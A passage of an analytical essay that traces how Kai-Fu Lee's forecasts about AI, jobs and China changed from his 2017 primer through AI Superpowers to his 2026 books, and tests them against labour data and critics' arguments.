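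The 19% is a relative figure. If employment of the less exposed young workers had risen from 100 to 105, employment of the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 85. Comparing young workers with one another removes the effect of anything that hurts all of them equally, such as a weak economy, but not the effect of a slump that hit the exposed occupations for some other reason. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. In France, the central bank reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A purely American cause is therefore unlikely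 to explain the whole gap.

The five-second rule sorts people by occupation, so it does not account for differences by age. SIEPR breaks down employment by age for customer service representatives and other occupations. In the exposed occupations, employment held steady or grew among older workers but fell among young ones. Perhaps beginners get more of the simple tasks, in which case the rule works better for tasks, as Ng had used it, than for jobs.

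US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), compared with about 4.4% in the month the book came out. Together with the payroll data, this makes Lee's forecast for 2027 look badly wrong, since AI would have to replace nearly half of all jobs in little more than a year for it to come true. The book's milder forecast, that unemployment would stay moderate, has held up so far, at least in the United States. But the reasoning behind it has hardly been tested, because Lee and Wang expected new jobs to make up for a great many lost ones, and unemployment is low mainly because few jobs have been lost.

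Ganglani cites a September 2026 projection from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that the US economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. This is close to what Lee and Wang described, though the share of jobs lost is smaller. McKinsey also expects only about one in seven displaced workers to move smoothly into a new job, so many workers could face hardship even if the economy gains jobs overall.

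### Career advice, then and now

Lee's first advice to the Columbia graduates was to start using AI tools before others in their field did. He imagined a doctor who saves 70 of 100 cancer patients and an early AI tool that saves 60, and guessed that together they might save 80. This can work if the doctor and the tool fail on different patients. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only 12 patients in 100, so a team that always knew which of the two to trust could save 88. The benefit of combining them shrinks as the tool becomes able to save more of the patients the doctor would save. Once it can save all of them, the advice is of little use to the doctor.

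Lee told Quartz that art and beauty were very hard for AI to replicate, and that it might be time for some people to switch to the humanities. Gershgorn pointed out that Google and Sony were already working on programs that made pictures and music. Nine years later, in Macau, Lee listed brainstorming and strategy among the work most at risk.

His view of physical work has changed more. In May 2017 he expected robots to cook, wash and clean within ten years, though in his Quartz essay that summer he thought humanoid robots in ordinary homes were a long way off. By August 2026 he was recommending manual jobs, because robots were far less capable than AI models. Beijing Daily reports that he distinguished closed work, such as an assembly line, from open-ended work, such as plumbing or repairing air conditioners, where every building is different. He also advised people to choose fields with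 little or no data. Both tests are better guides than counting seconds, and both would have classified the loan officer correctly.

Lee's last suggestion, which he called the most important, was to move toward work that depends on human relationships. He listed tour guides in 2017 and again in 2026. He told the Columbia graduates that AI would replace many teachers, but he now gives teaching as an example of caring work. He believes people will entrust their safety or their children only to another person. In 2024 he conceded that AI could imitate human warmth, but he thought people would not accept the imitation for at least 50 years. He gave no evidence for that figure, and someone who trains as a nurse or teacher on his advice is relying on it for a whole career.

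## What AI Superpowers kept and what it changed

### The New York Times article

On June 24, 2017, about a month after the Chinese primer came out, The New York Times published Lee's article on the real threat of AI. He worried that existing narrow AI would destroy jobs and concentrate wealth and power in the United States and China. He called the singularity an interesting question but not a pressing one.

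The Industrial Revolution had replaced artisans with assembly-line workers, but Lee thought AI would bring "a wide-scale decimation of jobs" without creating comparable new ones. He expected displaced workers to find it hard to train for creative or planning work, such as a trial lawyer's. Jobs that need people skills were easier to learn, but demand for them was limited. "How many bartenders does a society really need?" he asked. Less than six weeks earlier, he had told Columbia's graduates that jobs like bartending would solve the employment problem.

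In the Times he instead proposed that governments tax the companies that grew rich from AI and pay a "conditional universal basic income" to people in financial need. In return, recipients would train for a new job or spend a certain number of hours on "service of love," such as taking an elderly person to the doctor.

This plan only works in a country with very profitable AI companies to tax. Lee expected nearly all of them to be American or Chinese, because a company with more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Other countries would lose the jobs without getting the profits. They would have to ask the United States or China for welfare money and let that country's AI companies keep profiting from their people. Lee didn't consider that a government can also tax what a foreign company earns on its territory, as France began to do with large internet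 companies in 2019.

In China, Science and Technology Review grouped the article with the warnings of Musk and Hawking, although Lee had written it partly to draw attention away from such warnings. The translation may have contributed. In English, Lee wrote that AI would transform the world, "not always for the better." The journal quoted him in Chinese as writing that the technology does not entirely follow human will, which sounds much more like Hawking's warnings.

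The journal also quoted two researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences who were less worried about jobs. Wang Feiyue said that workers in places that really used AI had not been laid off but had changed roles, for example to monitoring the AI's performance. Yi Jianqiang also expected work to change rather than disappear. But a factory can keep some human roles and still need far fewer workers. The journal had presented the effect on the world order as Lee's new idea, but none of the experts it quoted discussed it.

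### The second book

*AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018 in English and Chinese. It was Lee's first book in English, and according to its website, it builds on the Times article. In *A tale of two tech giants*, Xing (2018) called it a good follow-up to the primer and reported that it was already on best-seller lists in the United States and at Amazon China.

In the table, the 2017 entries on technology, China and long-term risk come from Lee's talks and essays of that year.

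| | The 2017 primer | *AI Superpowers* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | General readers of Chinese | General readers of English and Chinese |
| Purpose | Explain AI and help people plan | Compare China with the United States and warn about jobs |
| Technology | Deep learning, one field at a time | The same, with most of the discovery done |
| China | A good place for AI start-ups | Will soon match or overtake the United States |
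| Jobs | About half replaced, but unemployment milder than feared | 40–50% of US jobs automatable, 20–25% unemployment |
| Remedies | New jobs and work alongside machines | Retraining, caring jobs and a state stipend |
| Long-term risk | No engineering basis for superintelligence | General AI decades or centuries away |

IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview with Lee, introduces *AI Superpowers* as "something of a bait and switch." Lee spends the first half of the book on the contest between China and the United States, then tells readers not to waste time worrying about who will win, because the real crisis is the loss of jobs in both countries.

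### The case for China

Lee's case for China depends on the claim that AI has moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In March 2018 he said that a breakthrough like deep learning had happened once in sixty years. Shymanska (2019), in *Book Review of "AI Superpowers"*, reports that he compared using AI for tasks such as driving and diagnosis to using electricity for lighting and industry. If everybody knows the algorithms, a country needs data, money, speed and many competent engineers more than it needs a few geniuses. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that China had an advantage in speed, execution, capital and data.

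Lee's main example for data was WeChat, which people in China use for messages, payments, taxis and medical appointments, so its owner, Tencent, knows a great deal about each user. He described a market for entrepreneurs so brutal that only very tough companies survive, and said these companies take on messy physical work that American companies avoid. The Chinese review site Dianping built its own payment system and a network of scooter riders to deliver food, while its American counterpart, Yelp, tried delivery and went back to reviews.

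*AI Superpowers* kept some of Lee's ideas from 2017. He had already praised Chinese companies such as Megvii in his April speech, and his three stages of AI became four waves in the new book. Schwarzman College lists them as internet AI, which learns from the data of online users; business AI, which cuts costs at banks and insurers; perception AI, which lets machines see and hear; and autonomous AI, such as self-driving cars. Lee got the fourth wave by splitting his first stage, data that businesses already hold, into two. His forecast that China would catch up or move ahead was a much bigger change. The publisher's blurb for the 2017 book was about people and machines and did not mention rivalry between countries.

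In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review in Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding praised Lee's chapters on Chinese companies and on jobs but thought he overrated China's position. They described deep learning as an ongoing series of small and medium-sized innovations, which would favor countries with strong basic research. They also pointed out that a data set is mostly useful for questions about that data. Records of what Chinese people buy and read help a company sell to them, but do little for, say, military AI.

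The economist Preston McAfee raised a related problem in *Review of AI Superpowers*, writing that if China's market is so unusual that only Chinese companies can succeed there, data from it will be nearly useless elsewhere. Lee came close to conceding this when he told IEEE Spectrum that Google's data from Estonia may not help its work in India. He meant that Tencent benefits from having similar users, but by the same reasoning its data may not help it in Brazil. He could still reply that China's home market is big enough to support world-class companies and that he never claimed that China led in everything. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge that he put the United States well ahead in business AI and self-driving cars.

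Lee was right that China would nearly catch up in AI, but mostly wrong about why. In a 2025 People's Daily interview, he said Chinese models were only a few months behind the best in the world. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. These systems use the transformer, which appeared more than a year before Lee declared the age of discovery over. They were also trained mostly on text and code, so China's records of payments and food deliveries gave it little advantage.

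### The job estimate

Lee expected that AI could automate close to half of US jobs within ten to twenty years, according to a review by AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thought to the ethics of AI. He expected the actual losses to be smaller. Zwetsloot and colleagues give his range as 40 to 50% of jobs, with unemployment rising by around 20 to 25%.

Of every 100 workers, 40 to 50 would have jobs that machines could do, and 20 to 25 would end up unemployed. The rest of those 40 to 50 would keep their jobs because their employers did not automate them, or would find new ones. Lee also cited a study by the consulting firm Bain, which found that 80% of workers would be affected by job losses or lower wages. On Lee's figures, most of that 80% would still be working, but for less money, because they would have to compete with the unemployed.

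Lee's forecast in *AI Superpowers* is more careful than the one he gave at Columbia. He estimated how many US jobs machines would be able to do, rather than how many of all human jobs they would replace, and allowed up to twice as long.

On the more pessimistic reading of Lee and Wang's forecast, up to 25 of every 100 workers would be left without work. That is also the top of the range in *AI Superpowers*, so the two books would have the same worst case even though the earlier one is more cheerful.

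Lee changed his way of sorting jobs more than his numbers. *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, his September 2018 essay in the Wall Street Journal, sorted jobs by how repetitive they are and how much they involve dealing with people. Lee wrote that AI could fully replace repetitive work with little human contact, such as preparing fast food or adjusting insurance claims. Bartenders and doctors would lose many of their main tasks but keep the contact with people. He considered social workers and chief executives safe for now, because their work is social and needs creativity or strategy.

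Unlike the five-second rule, these questions classify the loan officer's job as exposed. But Lee also assumed that creativity would protect jobs, and AI agents' progress on freelance projects has weakened that part of the test.

### Critics of the job estimate

In an October 2018 review of *AI Superpowers* for the New York Journal of Books, Robert Atkinson wrote that researchers in most legitimate studies expected AI to replace 10 to 25% of jobs and unemployment to stay below 8%. He accused Lee of the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so jobs lost to machines are not replaced by new ones.

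Suppose an insurer replaces 20 clerks who earned $50,000 each and saves $1 million a year. If competition forces the insurer to lower its prices, its customers have another $1 million to spend on other things. That could pay for up to 20 new jobs at the same wage, for example in restaurants or home repair. Atkinson argued that this is why two centuries of new machines have not reduced the number of jobs.

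Lee told IEEE Spectrum that he would agree with this "if we had enough time," but that earlier revolutions took a century or longer and AI would take about one generation. The customers can spend their savings at once, while a clerk may need years to learn another trade. Lee also expected a few companies to dominate AI markets. An insurer without serious competitors could keep the $1 million as profit, and its owners might spend only a small part of it.

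Atkinson had already countered this argument, noting that the rate of profit had hardly changed in half a century while productivity more than doubled. The evidence since then is mixed. US unemployment is well within Atkinson's limit so far, though the period in Lee's estimate has barely begun. Lee's concern about who gets the money has some support, although many things besides AI affect workers' share of income. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, December 2026).

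McAfee thought both sides were asking the wrong question, since nearly all technology replaces some work. He asked whether AI requires more skill from workers, as the bulldozer did, or less, as the cotton gin did. Lee described AI as very good at narrow tasks, which suggested to McAfee that it would mostly be a tool for experts, and that wages for skilled work would rise and encourage people to learn. Lee also expected AI to favor skilled people, but he concluded that many others would have nothing left to offer. They disagreed mainly about how many workers could acquire the skills in time. Neither had good evidence, and McAfee pointed out that Lee emphasized data but made his forecasts "with no data whatsoever behind them."

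### Cancer, care and the stipend

In September 2013, doctors told Lee that he had stage-four lymphoma. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on his firm's website, Lee recalls that until then he had got up twice a night to answer email and given his family as little time as he could without causing complaints. Facing death, he regretted this more than anything. He concluded that a person's worth does not come from work, and that people, unlike machines, can love.

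Lee made his experience of illness the turning point of *AI Superpowers*. McAfee thought it interesting but out of place, "almost a Hollywood movie moment." It is part of the argument, though. Lee believed that most people need work to feel that they matter, in which case money alone won't help those who lose their jobs. His illness persuaded him that caring for others could also give them a purpose. But one man's recovery is weak evidence about what millions of unemployed people would want to do.

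For this reason Lee rejected a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen. In the Wall Street Journal essay he called it a painkiller and suspected that Silicon Valley liked it because it would let technology companies carry on with a clear conscience. He instead proposed a "social investment stipend", a decent income that the government would pay to people who cared for others, served their community or studied. Eligible activities would include raising children at home, nursing a sick relative, restoring the environment and recording the memories of elderly neighbors.

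The change from the Times article was smaller than the new name suggests, because the "conditional universal basic income" of 2017 had also required training or service. Lee dropped the language of welfare for the needy and widened the list of activities. He did not specify the cost, saying it would depend on how quickly and severely AI affected each economy. If 25 of every 100 workers lost their jobs and each received half an average wage, the total would equal a sixth of what the other 75 earned. Lee wanted the wealth created by AI to pay for it, so the plan depends on the large profits that Atkinson thought competition would prevent.

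Lee also expected some caring jobs to pay for themselves. He told IEEE Spectrum that if AI made the diagnoses, medical caregivers might train for four years instead of ten. Care would become cheaper, and patients could get much more than five minutes with a caregiver. This partly answers his question about bartenders, because a lower price can create new demand.

### Why the tone darkened

Lee may have written reassuringly for China and grimly for America because, as Atkinson noted, Chinese elites were cheering AI while people in the West worried about it. But *AI Superpowers* also appeared in Chinese, which weighs against this explanation. So does Lee's speech to graduates of National Taiwan University in early June 2017, in which he gave the same forecast he gave Columbia's graduates and also talked about his cancer and about love.

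Lee's tone seems to have depended more on the occasion than on the language. In his graduation speech in Taipei, he was optimistic about the prospects of people AI would displace, and expected 80 to 90% of job opportunities to be in person-to-person services. He had been similarly hopeful in English at Columbia. Three weeks after the Taipei speech, he wrote in the Times that service jobs would not be enough. He had more reason to warn newspaper readers than graduates, whom a speaker is expected to encourage. *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer that helps readers plan their careers, is closer to the speech.

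Lee may also have changed his mind. His remarks about bartenders are the best evidence, though in the Blueprint essay, which evidently also dates from 2017, he was hopeful that caring jobs could replace "many, if not all" of those lost. His cancer can't explain a change, because he fell ill more than three years before the primer came out. He was still pessimistic in slides published by NYU (2020): "AI Displaces Jobs Much More Than It Creates."

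Wang may also have made the primer more moderate, since Lee wrote the darker AI Superpowers without him. Lee sounded gloomier in his 2017 interviews than in the primer, which fits this explanation, but there is no direct evidence of what Wang contributed or whether the two disagreed.

### The 2026 book

Lee launched 《AI未来已来》 ("The AI Future Is Here") at Peking University in August 2026. The subtitle promises benefits for chief executives, organizations and individuals, in that order, so the book is no longer aimed mainly at worried employees, as the 2017 book was. That May, Huanqiu's *李开复给CEO划重点* (2026) ("Kai-Fu Lee's Key Points for CEOs") reported a speech in which Lee called AI agents, which his company sells, "super employees" and predicted that AI would eventually write 99% of code.

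Lee also published an English book for executives, *AI Native*, that autumn. In its summary, Penguin Random House (2026) calls "AI will let us shrink the workforce" one of the "four lies" told to chief executives. It also advertises that top agents can finish the smartest people's workday in less time than a coffee break. Both claims could be true if companies use the extra capacity to do more instead of dismissing people. The message is still odd, because by December Lee thought his old forecast of job losses was too low.

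At the launch in August, Lee told reporters that AI was better at "left brain" work but had no "right brain," meaning intuition and creative thinking. He said AI models could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on their own. These remarks shorten the primer's list of human strengths, but he now gave the advice mainly to exceptional young people who hoped to build the next Google. His claim about creativity is hard to reconcile with his later warning about brainstorming and strategy.

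For everyone else, Beijing Daily reports, he recommended work that depends on trust. He expected people to keep buying insurance and homes face to face for a long time, and companies to keep needing salespeople who know their biggest customers. He also advised people to become responsible enough for others to trust them to manage AI. This adds a new reason to employ people, which is that someone can be held accountable when the machine makes a mistake. That reason would remain even if AI became better at the work itself.
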